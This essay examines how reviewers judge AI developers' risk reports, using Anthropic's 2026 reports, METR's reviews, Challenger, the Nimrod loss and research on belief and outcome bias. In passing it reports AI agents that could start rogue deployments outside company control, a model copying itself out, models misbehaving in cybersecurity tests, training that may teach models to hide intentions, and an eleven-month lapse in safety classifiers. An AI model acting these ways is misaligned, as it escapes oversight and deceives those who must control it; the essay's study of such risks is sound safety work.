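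**The method stays reliable.** A method that works in one situation will probably work in similar ones, but it can be hard to tell which situations are similar. For example, the argument from the Moon's survival worked much better for fast strangelets than for slow ones. This is the most doubtful of the four conditions, and whether it holds from one AI model to the next is a large question.

The advantage of a reliable method shrinks quickly when its conditions might not hold. That advantage was 45 percentage points in the navigation example. If each condition has an independent 90% chance of holding, and the method makes no difference unless all four hold, the expected advantage is about 30 points. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 3 points.

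Olsson, Tjøstheim and colleagues (2023), in *The Cognitive Basis of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Value Problem*, admitted that the original paper gave no detailed evidence that the conditions normally hold. They argued that the conditions more or less describe what it means for an organism to be cognitively well adapted to its environment. If so, there is less reason to expect them to hold in a new environment.

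### The machine and the cup

Pritchard thinks Goldman and Olsson have made a simple error. The swamping problem is about whether a good cup of coffee is better because a reliable machine made it. A reliable machine is valuable because it will make good coffee tomorrow, but that doesn't make today's cup any better.

Olsson concedes that coming from a reliable process may not make the belief itself more valuable. He claims only that the whole state of knowing is more valuable, because it indicates that more true beliefs will follow. A medical test result can be good in the same way, because it indicates good health without causing it.

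Pritchard seems to be right that a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine. This matters less to regulators than to philosophers, because regulators also have to judge how reliably the developer assesses risk. The argument in a risk report is a sample of that process, and the regulator will rely on the developer again.

Joachim Horvath objected that people who use a bad method usually have good ones too, so a lucky true belief needn't mean they will do worse in future. Olsson replied that someone who asks an unreliable witness instead of going to look will probably do the same next time. Anthropic had other ways to assess Opus 4.6 but still relied on the same staff survey in two reports about it, though this is only one example from one model.

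Another objection is that a false belief from a reliable method predicts future true beliefs nearly as well as a true belief from the same method. Olsson answered that the true belief is still more valuable because truth is valuable in itself. But if the objection is even roughly right, a reviewer who wants to predict the quality of a developer's later conclusions should ignore whether the present conclusion is true when grading its reasoning. A reviewer can't do this with METR's "critical" grade, because it requires disagreement with the conclusion.

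Goldman and Olsson also suggest that people come to value reliable methods for their own sake, much as they value good motives even when those motives achieve nothing. Pritchard calls this a kind of fetishism and compares it to a miser's love of money. A regulator who demanded an elaborate safety case for a pocket calculator would make a similar mistake.

Isaac Levi raised a different difficulty, that nobody ever has to choose between knowing something and merely being right about it. People generally think their reasons for a belief are good. Olsson replies that somebody else can often see the difference. In his example, a traveller to Larissa has to choose the correct road at three junctions. A local guide recommends the right-hand road at the first junction and offers to come along the rest of the way. A friend tells the traveller that the guide is correct this time, but only by luck.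 The traveller should still take the right-hand road, but now has a good reason to refuse the guide's help at the other two junctions.

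## Why might a badly argued conclusion matter more for later models?

The guide at the first junction on the road to Larissa was right by luck, and the traveller had reason to doubt the guide's next answer. With AI there is a further reason for doubt. Each new model is usually more capable than the last, so a conclusion that was once easy to get right becomes harder to get right. The worry has four steps:

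1. The claim that a model poses very little risk is often true today because the model is too weak to do much harm. Even a poor argument for the claim reaches the right answer.
2. Models improve, so the margin between what they can do and what would be dangerous shrinks.
3. The outside evidence that has made up for weak arguments, such as months of public use, arrives after the developer has decided to use or release the model.
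4. A method that was right only because of the margin will therefore go wrong at some point, and its record will give no warning.

Invented numbers can illustrate the fourth step. Suppose catastrophe becomes possible at 100 on a scale of danger, and successive models are at 10, 20, 30 and so on. A developer's method underestimates the danger by 30 points. The developer correctly declares each of the first nine models to be below 100. The tenth model is at 100, but the method puts it at 70. The developer therefore misjudges the tenth, eleventh and twelfth models, and raises the alarm only at the thirteenth.

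A perfect method would have had the same record over the first nine models, so nobody could have told the two methods apart by checking their conclusions. But the 30-point error was there from the start, and examining how the developer took its readings might have revealed it on the first model.

### The Challenger O-rings

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), he described how officials had persuaded themselves that the seals were safe.

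All 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned, although on several of them gas had eroded the O-rings or leaked past them. On a flight in January 1985, the erosion was one-third of the ring's radius deep. In an experiment, engineers had cut into a ring and found that it failed only when the cut was a full radius deep. Officials concluded that the seal had "a safety factor of three".

Feynman thought this a strange use of the term. A bridge with a safety factor of three can carry three times the expected load without damage. If an ordinary load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Likewise, the O-rings were not supposed to erode, so any erosion meant that something unexpected was happening. Nobody could explain why the erosion had stopped at a third of the radius, so there were no grounds for saying it would stop there next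 time. There was a mathematical model of the erosion, but its makers had fitted it to past data without understanding the physics, and some of the data points were twice the predicted value.

Officials also took successful flights as proof of safety. Feynman found that they often accepted a risk because an earlier shuttle had flown with it and returned, and that their standards gradually slackened. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. Twenty-four safe flights favoured the managers' figure by a factor of only about 1.3, because such a run was almost certain if the managers were right but still had a 79% chance if the engineers were.

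The margin shrank at Challenger's launch, when the air temperature was about 36°F (2°C), 15°F colder than at any earlier launch. Cold rubber is slower to spring back into place and seal a joint. The commission later found heat damage to the O-rings on four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above, and on every launch below 61°F. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against it, and their managers overruled them.

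Challenger supports most of the fourth step, but there were plenty of warnings. The erosion was a reason to doubt that past flights showed anything about the next one (an undercutting defeater), but officials read it as reassurance. A bad method may do the most damage by leading people to misread warnings.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. The shuttles did not become steadily more dangerous, because the safety margin on each flight depended partly on the weather. People also remember Challenger because it failed. Other machines with equally poor safety arguments have presumably run for decades without an accident, so the case shows that such failures happen but not how often.

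### Anthropic's margin between February and August

In February 2026, the first step seemed to hold for automated research. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 in a summary table as "far from being able to fully automate" research and development in key fields. METR faulted the argument in May but accepted the conclusion. Anthropic's next report, published on 14 August, covered its models up to 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2.

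By then the margin was smaller. Anthropic's clearest evaluations had saturated, with models scoring so high that the tests could no longer measure improvement, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Claude was writing a large majority of the code going into Anthropic's production systems. The company said this had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

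This was the partial acceleration that METR had said was missing from the February argument. The omission probably did not change the conclusion about Opus 4.6. Six months later, acceleration was the main thing to watch, and a developer that still looked only for full automation would have found nothing to report.

Staff opinion had also changed since the February survey, in which Anthropic counted nobody who expected the model to match a junior researcher soon. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted that substantial numbers of engineers were starting to say models might fully replace junior employees within several months.

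Anthropic also had a new test, CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's staff had already solved. Mythos Preview, from April, scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thought a model able to replace its whole research staff would score about 85%. Model 2's 22-point shortfall is some comfort, but it could become another "safety factor of three" unless someone can explain why full replacement would begin at about 85% and not at 70%, and how quickly the next model might get there.

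The official rating for automated research seems to have risen one step, from "very low" in Anthropic's February table to "low" in August. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, instead describes the rating as staying at "low" with noticeably less conviction.

In November, METR assessed the August argument in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automation. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also estimated that by October capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with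 a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR cautioned that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

A model can cross this threshold and still be a long way from causing a catastrophe. Anthropic is most concerned about a runaway process in which AI improves AI, with effects equivalent to scaling up its systems at least a thousandfold within a year. Mowshowitz reports that a doubling is meant as an early sign of this process and does not mean that it has begun. The margin is therefore shrinking, as stated in the second step, but nobody has established how much is left.

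In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's tests of public models that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved. In its August section on misalignment, Anthropic listed as a limitation of its argument that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". If they do, the invented example is too optimistic in assuming a steady ten points per model, and a developer could use up the whole margin between one report and the next.

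Other margins were shrinking too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. METR judged that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, running outside the company's control, but could not have made them highly robust. It expected that limit to weaken substantially within months.

### Evidence that comes too late, or never

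METR's agreement about Opus 4.6 depended heavily on what the public had seen the model do. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, so there will be no similar evidence for it. If the most capable models stay inside the companies that make them, reviewers will never get the kind of evidence that did most to make up for a weak argument in the spring of 2026.

Outside reviews take time too. METR's opinion of the July models' effect on research came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date the report covered.

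Evidence about a model is scarcest when a developer first lets its own staff use it. Anthropic now reviews models before that point, which Mowshowitz welcomes. But this review is much shorter than the one before a public release, and its evidence comes mostly or entirely from versions of the model saved earlier in training.

A developer can reduce this problem by deciding in stages. Anthropic first used Model 2 only in limited, better-controlled settings, so that it could learn from that stage before deciding on wider use. The third step is therefore too strong as a general rule. Staging works well for harms that build up gradually and that somebody would notice. It works less well for irreversible harms, such as a model copying itself out of the company, because one occurrence at the first stage may be enough to do the damage. Staging also requires the developer to know what warning signs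 to look for. The 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster were stages of a sort, but they did not prevent it.

### Eleven months without a filter

For biological weapons, even the first step was no longer true by February. That month, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 had high levels of knowledge in biology and chemistry. The company rated the risk that its models would help someone make a known type of weapon as "very low but not negligible", a rating that depended largely on safeguards. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones.

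In August, Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. According to The Next Web, some 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of the vendors had no screening that could have stopped even a poorly resourced attacker. A software flag intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody reviewing the logs would have noticed the gap.

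Anthropic then had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from people whose job was to try to get harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the rest. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

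Even so, Anthropic revised its February rating for this category from "very low" to "low", so by its own later account the February conclusion was too optimistic. The correction was small, one step on a scale without numbers, but it means that nobody can cite this as a case where a flawed argument reached the right conclusion.

A risk rating concerns what could have happened, so finding no harm doesn't show that the first rating was correct. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. If no attacker did, that was due to luck, not the classifiers. The case resembles that of the imagined developer whose filter was off but whose model happened not to know the dangerous procedure, except that here the model knew a lot.

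The fault was in a premise. Anthropic now says its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". In the terms of Assurance 2.0, the argument needed a side-claim that Anthropic had considered every route to its models, which was false. A reviewer could not have discovered the faulty flag from the document alone. But if the reviewer had insisted on seeing the side-claim written down, they might have asked which traffic the classifiers covered, and someone at Anthropic might have checked.

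The revision did not change February's conclusion about automated research, the one METR examined in May. That conclusion still looks right for Opus 4.6 despite the poor argument for it, but another February conclusion needed correcting within six months.

Anthropic said the gap implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", much as in the example of the careful and careless safety teams.

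Anthropic was similarly cautious about misalignment, raising its risk rating from "very low" to "low" after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. It said that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that the change reflected uncertainty. A developer that allows for mistakes in its own argument should do this. Mowshowitz was inclined to call the risk "medium", though he pointed out that these labels have no strict definitions.

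### Does every model get a fresh argument?

A good reply to the worry about later models is that nobody will rely on the February report to decide about a model built in 2027. The developer will write a new report with new tests, and reviewers can reject its argument then if it is bad. If the new argument is good, the old flaw did no harm. Perfecting an argument about an obsolete model also takes time away from work on the current one.

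The August report partly supports this. The worst faults of the February survey did not carry over to every later argument. Anthropic had rebuilt its argument about misalignment, added CoBench, and discussed the speed of research as well as full automation. It also published the classifier gap itself.

But developers do reuse material. Anthropic argued that the assessment in its 2025 pilot report also applied to future models within a stated scope, as METR noted at the time. Anthropic's document on Mythos Preview defines the threat of sabotage in almost the same words as in February. Its redaction procedure is also nearly the same as the pilot's, in which Anthropic (2025) showed the redacted passages to an internal team and to METR and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

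Reusing part of an earlier report saves work and makes reports easier to compare, but any flaw in that part carries over. The August report has the same eight pathways to catastrophe as the February one, from deliberately poor work on safety research to interference in government decisions. Mowshowitz objects that dealing with eight listed dangers is weak evidence about a danger nobody listed, especially when the developer designed its defences with those eight in mind. If he is right, the February report already had this flaw, but it probably mattered less then because the August report covers more capable models.

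Reviewers also set precedents. Once a reviewer accepts an argument, the developer can reasonably expect a similar one to pass next time, and a reviewer who then objects will have to explain what changed. Feynman described this happening at NASA, where having accepted a risk once became a reason to accept it again. There are too few reviews of AI risk reports to know whether the same thing is happening with them. METR stated in May that it accepted the conclusion on other evidence, so Anthropic can't cite that review as approval of its reasoning, as it could have if METR had published only the word "agree".

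Criticizing bad reasoning now can also help people argue better about later models. Bowman and colleagues released the pilot report "as practice" for obligations that Anthropic might have later. The best time to practice is while models are weak, because mistakes do little harm then, but people learn from practice only if somebody points out their mistakes. A team that hears only that its conclusion was right has no reason to change how it works. It is uncertain how much the practice will help, because arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous is different from arguing that safeguards will contain a dangerous one. The classifier gap suggests that the second kind of argument depends much more on knowing exactly what is running inside the company.

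### When the same mistake happens twice

Errors in carrying out a plan raise the same question as errors in an argument. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), Anthropic at least twice accidentally let the system that scores a model during training see the model's private reasoning, which may teach a model to hide its intentions. Redwood argues that after noticing the first error, Anthropic should have changed its procedures so that it couldn't recur. Redwood guesses that one or two people could have caught most such errors with a couple of weeks of work.

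Redwood accepts that the consequences so far are minor, because the models are not very dangerous. It worries about what the mistakes imply about the process. Developers plan to use safety tests to decide when to stop, and these errors can make a test misleading without anyone noticing. The errors also become more likely as companies hand development over to AI systems, which tend to do well on whatever their trainers check and may overlook the rest. Redwood thinks a similar mistake with much stronger systems could be fatal.

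The shuttle programme offers some support for this. After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joints, and the O-rings caused no further disaster. But NASA's habit of reasoning did not change. It went on launching shuttles whose fuel tanks shed insulating foam, and came to treat the damage as routine because the shuttles kept returning. In 2003, Columbia broke up on re-entry after foam had punched a hole in its wing, and another seven people died.

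Redwood does not, however, regard these incidents as representative of how carefully Anthropic works. Anthropic's risk reports did not depend much on being able to read a model's private reasoning, so protecting it was not a priority, and Redwood expects the company to try harder on the central parts of its safety plan. The classifier gap is harder to excuse this way, because in February Anthropic had named those classifiers among its main protections against biological weapons.

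All these failures are public because Anthropic disclosed them, and Redwood gives it credit for that. A developer that searched less carefully, or published less, would appear to have a better process. A reviewer judging a process by its repeated mistakes therefore needs to know how hard the developer looked for them.

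## Do reviewers who already believe the conclusion check the argument?

Someone who already thinks a model is safe has little reason to look for errors in an argument for its safety. This could be a problem in reviews of AI risk. METR, for example, agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in each of its first three reviews, and it also had to grade the reasoning. Psychologists have run many experiments on whether people can judge an argument's reasoning separately from its conclusion.

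### Cigarettes and addictive things

Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, studied it with syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises. Here are two of theirs, slightly reworded:

- No cigarettes are cheap, and some addictive things are cheap. Therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes.
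- No addictive things are cheap, and some cigarettes are cheap. Therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The first is valid, because the cheap addictive things can't be cigarettes. The second has the same believable conclusion but is invalid, because its premises could be true even if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette.

In the first experiment, 24 students each read four short passages containing such arguments. They had to assume that everything in the passage was true and say whether the conclusion necessarily followed. Two further experiments used 64 and 32 students. The table gives the percentage who accepted each kind of argument.

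| Experiment | Valid, believable | Invalid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92% | 92% | 46% | 8% |
| Second | 86% | 66% | 62% | 13% |
| Third | 91% | 67% | 53% | 6% |

The students in the first experiment accepted invalid arguments exactly as often as valid ones when the conclusion was believable. The later groups did better, but still accepted about two-thirds of the invalid ones. They were much better at spotting invalid arguments when they didn't believe the conclusion.

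This affects how much we can learn from a reviewer's approval. Suppose half of a batch of arguments are valid and the reviewers behave like the students in the third experiment. An argument they accept is then valid about 90% of the time if its conclusion is unbelievable, but only 58% of the time if its conclusion is believable, which is little better than the 50% we would expect without any review.

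The bias can't explain METR's verdict in May 2026, when it agreed with Anthropic about the risk but rejected the argument. It could have influenced the October 2025 verdict, when METR accepted both the conclusion and the argument. METR published a dozen objections to the October report, so agreement didn't stop it from checking, but a reviewer who agrees with the conclusion might still rate each fault as less serious.

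### Careless reading, or a misunderstanding?

One explanation of belief bias is selective scrutiny. As Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe it in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. A rival explanation is that people do consider the premises but misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, so when the premises neither prove the conclusion nor rule it out, they go with what they already believe.

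Evans and colleagues asked some students to think aloud, and what the students said did not fit selective scrutiny very well. They ignored the premises and talked only about the conclusion in 43% of problems with believable conclusions and 38% of those with unbelievable ones, a difference too small to account for the large gap in acceptance rates.

A safety reviewer who skips the evidence needs to be told to read it, but reading it may not be enough. A reviewer could read every page about the twelve testers, note correctly that twelve failures are consistent with a success rate below one in a thousand, and pass the argument. The reviewer also needs to ask what other success rates are consistent with those failures.

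The order in which students considered the premises and conclusion also seemed to matter. Students who mentioned only the conclusion accepted 73% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions. The rate was 78% among those who began with the conclusion and then went back to the premises, and 54% among those who began with the premises. The groups were small, with only about 20 responses in each of the last two. Evans and colleagues also did not assign anyone to a particular order, so better reasoners may simply prefer to start with the premises. Still, going back to the premises after reading the conclusion didn't appear to help, and most published risk reports put the conclusion on the first page.

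Belief bias has replicated well. In *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, Robison and Unsworth (2016) found that their 157 participants were slower and less accurate when belief and logic conflicted. In a medical paper, *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?*, participants got 99% of problems right when belief and logic agreed and 55% when they conflicted. Students in the third 1983 experiment got 43% of the conflicting problems right.

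### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as better when it happens to turn out well. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 55-year-old man with chest pain who could have a bypass operation. It would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in the other.

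Twenty students rated this and other medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). They gave the physician's decision an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had known the same things in both versions. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised ratings by an average of 0.7 points. The experimenters asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias.

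The students may have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't. Another experiment made such a suspicion very unlikely by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. This time, people given the unhappy ending read only that the operation had failed. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a bigger gap than in the original study. In the original, many students had seen both versions and said they remembered and repeated their earlier answer.

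Most people in the replication thought the outcome *should* count, so their bias was consistent with their own standards, unlike the students' bias. But the 44 who said it shouldn't count also gave higher ratings after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

The effect is less well established outside judgments of decision quality. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* looked for an effect of luck on people's judgments of how ethical a decision was, and did not find one in its main test.

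Baron and Hershey point out that when we don't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reasonable clue that something was wrong with the decision. A regulator who can't see a developer's unpublished evidence may therefore learn something from the developer's record. METR was in a different position in May 2026 because it had Anthropic's argument to examine. Three uneventful months of public use were good evidence about the model, but they couldn't make the staff survey better evidence than it had been in February.

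### Near misses

A near miss is an event in which only luck prevented a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants gave the manager similar ratings after a near miss and after a success, but significantly different ratings after a failure.

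In a second set of studies, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. This is roughly how NASA's managers treated the eroded O-rings before Challenger.

A right conclusion from a bad argument is a kind of near miss, since the method failed but nothing went wrong. Anthropic had another near miss when its biological classifiers did not cover its contractors for eleven months. It found no clearly concerning misuse but still raised its risk rating. The participants in these studies tended to do the opposite.

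### What about experts?

None of these experiments gave a trained safety reviewer a safety argument to assess. The syllogism studies used students, who had a few minutes for each problem and nothing at stake. METR's reviewers had weeks, could question the developer, and were there to find faults. They were also judging how strongly evidence supports a claim, which takes a different skill from spotting an invalid syllogism.

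The closest evidence about experts comes mostly from medicine and concerns outcome bias. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site, describes a trial with 21 anaesthesia cases, each in two versions that differed only in whether the patient's injury was mild or severe. Experienced anaesthesiologists were about 30% more likely to call the care substandard when the injury was severe.

*Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine* (St Emlyn's) reports another trial, which gave clinicians three cases. They rated the care of a patient with a swollen leg as good if the patient recovered and poor if the patient died the next day. A headache case produced a similar effect, but a chest pain case did not. Senior clinicians were just as biased as junior ones, although Aiyer and colleagues cite other work in which seniority reduced the bias.

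Expertise therefore doesn't remove outcome bias, at least in medicine. It may help more with belief bias, because people can learn to recognise invalid arguments. But a safety expert has stronger opinions than a student about which systems are safe, which could make belief bias worse.

### The Nimrod was "safe anyway"

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

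Haddon-Cave found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the safety case had become a matter of filling in forms. The contractor, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Anyone who read the safety case as if the aircraft's safety were in doubt could have seen that something was wrong without analysing the logic.

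Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that the task was to show from existing documents that the aircraft was safe, not to look for gaps. Haddon-Cave called this kind of work "archaeological". In his later speech *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), he listed "prior assumptions of safety" and audits that looked only at process among the faults of the military system. His review had recommended the name "Risk Cases" instead of "Safety Cases", presumably so that people would start from the risks.

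Thirty years of flying was also weaker evidence than it seemed. If the fleet had faced a 1% chance of such a fire every year, it would still have had about a 74% chance of going 30 years without one.

An inquiry held after 14 deaths may suffer from outcome bias, and the anaesthesiologists' ratings suggest that Haddon-Cave might have judged the same document less harshly if the aircraft had landed safely. This possible bias doesn't excuse the safety case, because reviewers could have counted its unresolved hazards in 2005. But it is a reason to be careful with his claim, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, that a competent safety case would have found the fire risks and avoided the loss.

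The conclusion of the Nimrod's safety case was false, so the case isn't an example of being right for bad reasons. But before the fire, the people who thought the aircraft was safe had no way of knowing the conclusion was false. They would have said that the paperwork was poor but the conclusion was obviously right.

### Two reviewers, different faults

Reviewers can also miss faults for reasons unrelated to belief. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for bad reasoning in three real safety cases. These covered a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, a Swiss store for radioactive waste, and the control of European airspace as a whole. Two team members read each document independently and then agreed on a list of faults.

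| Safety case | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

(The pair later decided that one of A's three objections to the waste case was mistaken.)

The overlap is very small. The counts in the first row differ partly because one faulty inference kept appearing and A stopped marking it after the first few times. But counting that inference only once makes the agreement look worse, since just one of the 15 distinct faults was found by both.

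The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many faults neither reviewer found. In the whole-airspace case, B found four of A's ten faults, or 40%. If the eight faults B found were also 40% of the total, there were about 20 faults, and neither reviewer found about six of them. This assumes that the reviewers worked independently and that all the faults were equally easy to see. Some are surely easier to see than others, and both reviewers would tend to find those, so the real number missed is probably higher.

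Greenwell and colleagues' results suggest that when one reviewer finds nothing wrong, a second may well find something. But they had only two reviewers, A had more training in logic, and they weren't trying to measure agreement. They also didn't record whether the reviewers believed the conclusions. B found no fault in the waste case, which both reviewers considered the most convincing of the three, but it may just have been the best argument.

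### Is it reasonable to check less?

Reviewers have limited time, so it seems sensible to spend it on the claims most likely to be wrong. A physicist who gets a proof that energy isn't conserved will look for the mistake, and will probably look less hard for one in a new proof that energy is conserved.

Logic supports the physicist. A sound argument can't have a false conclusion, so if the conclusion is false, there must be a fault somewhere. If the conclusion is true, that is at least some evidence that the argument is sound. Let $s$ be the share of arguments that are sound, and $t$ the share of unsound arguments that reach a true conclusion anyway. Then the chance that an argument with a true conclusion is sound is

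$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,t}$$

Suppose half of all arguments are sound. If only 20% of the unsound ones reach true conclusions, a true conclusion raises the chance that an argument is sound from 50% to 83%, and a reviewer can reasonably check it a little less carefully. If 95% of the unsound ones reach true conclusions, the chance rises only to 51%.

Arguments that a current AI model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe are probably closer to the second case, as long as most models are too weak to do much harm. Agreeing with the conclusion is then almost no evidence that the argument is valid, and is a poor reason to check the argument less.

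Already believing the conclusion may still be a good reason to spend the time on something else. If a reviewer has strong evidence of their own that the model is harmless, finding a flaw in the developer's argument won't change this month's decision, and another model may need the attention more. I think this is the best defence of light checking, but it only justifies saying "we didn't check the argument closely", not giving a grade of "sufficient", which readers will take to mean that somebody checked it closely.

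### What helps?

Telling people to be logical isn't enough. In their third experiment, Evans and colleagues rewrote the instructions to stress that students should answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the passage. The students still accepted 67% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

Removing the prose around an argument might help more. In the second experiment, one group saw only the premises and conclusion. They accepted 44% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 63% to 75% in the other three groups. Each group had only 16 students, so the difference could easily be chance.

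Aiyer and colleagues cite 2016 work by Sezer and others that reduced outcome bias by drawing people's attention to the decision-makers' intentions before asking for a rating. In later experiments, MBA students and NASA staff looked at near misses more critically when messages stressed accountability and the importance of the project.

A reviewer could also judge the evidence before seeing what the developer concluded from it. In the twelve-tester case, a colleague would tell the reviewer only that twelve amateurs had two hours each and all failed, and ask what success rate this rules out. A reviewer who answered "anything above about 20%" would be unlikely to accept "one in a thousand" afterwards. The think-aloud results make this approach promising, but they come from students who chose their own order. The approach would also be hard to use for a well-known model, since the reviewer will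 usually already have an opinion about it.

### AI reviewers

In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) noted that checking safety arguments by hand takes expensive expertise, and proposed using software to look for fallacies. A language model could now read a whole risk report in minutes, but it may have learned belief bias from the human writing it was trained on.

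*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, published in 2024, used syllogisms, among other problems, to test whether a model more readily calls an argument valid when its conclusion is believable. Its general finding is in the title. The models it tested are now old, and newer ones are far better at formal logic, so they may make few such mistakes with syllogisms. But that wouldn't show how they handle a staff survey or a set of test scores, where they have to judge how much the evidence supports the conclusion and no formal rule gives the answer.

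This bias is easier to test for in a model than in a person. Many of Baron and Hershey's students remembered their first answer when they saw the second version of a case, whereas a model can start afresh each time. A regulator could give it the same evidence and reasoning twice, once about a system that everyone considers harmless and once about one that sounds dangerous, and see whether its grade for the reasoning changes. The regulator would have to make sure that changing the system didn't affect the argument's actual strength.

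Greenwell's two readers were useful together because they noticed different things. Running one model many times may not give the same benefit, however, because the runs could all miss the same fault.

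## What is the case for judging by the conclusion alone?

Checking an argument closely takes time, and reviewers do it unreliably. A regulator could skip this check, form a best estimate of the risk from all the available evidence, and act on that estimate alone. The regulator would still read the developer's test results, but would not hold a badly argued document against a model that other evidence shows to be safe enough.

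### Bad reasoning doesn't hurt anyone

An accident does the same harm however well the developer argued that the system was safe. Suppose model A has an excellent safety case that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in 10,000 per year. Model B has a careless one, but a reviewer has good independent grounds for putting its risk at one in a million per year. A regulator who allows only systems with well-argued safety cases would allow A and block B, although A is a hundred times as dangerous.

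Judging by the conclusion alone fits the purpose of a safety case. Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case must ultimately be about outcomes, that is, whether the system is safe enough, and not about whether the developer followed a standard or used the best tests. Safe systems with bad arguments also seem to be common. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 discussion among safety engineers, one participant warned that it is often wrong to infer that a system is unsafe because its argument is "full of holes".

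But a regulator can't observe the risk and has to rely on somebody's argument about it. In the example, the case for judging by the conclusion depends on whether the reviewer has good grounds for trusting model B, and someone still has to check those grounds.

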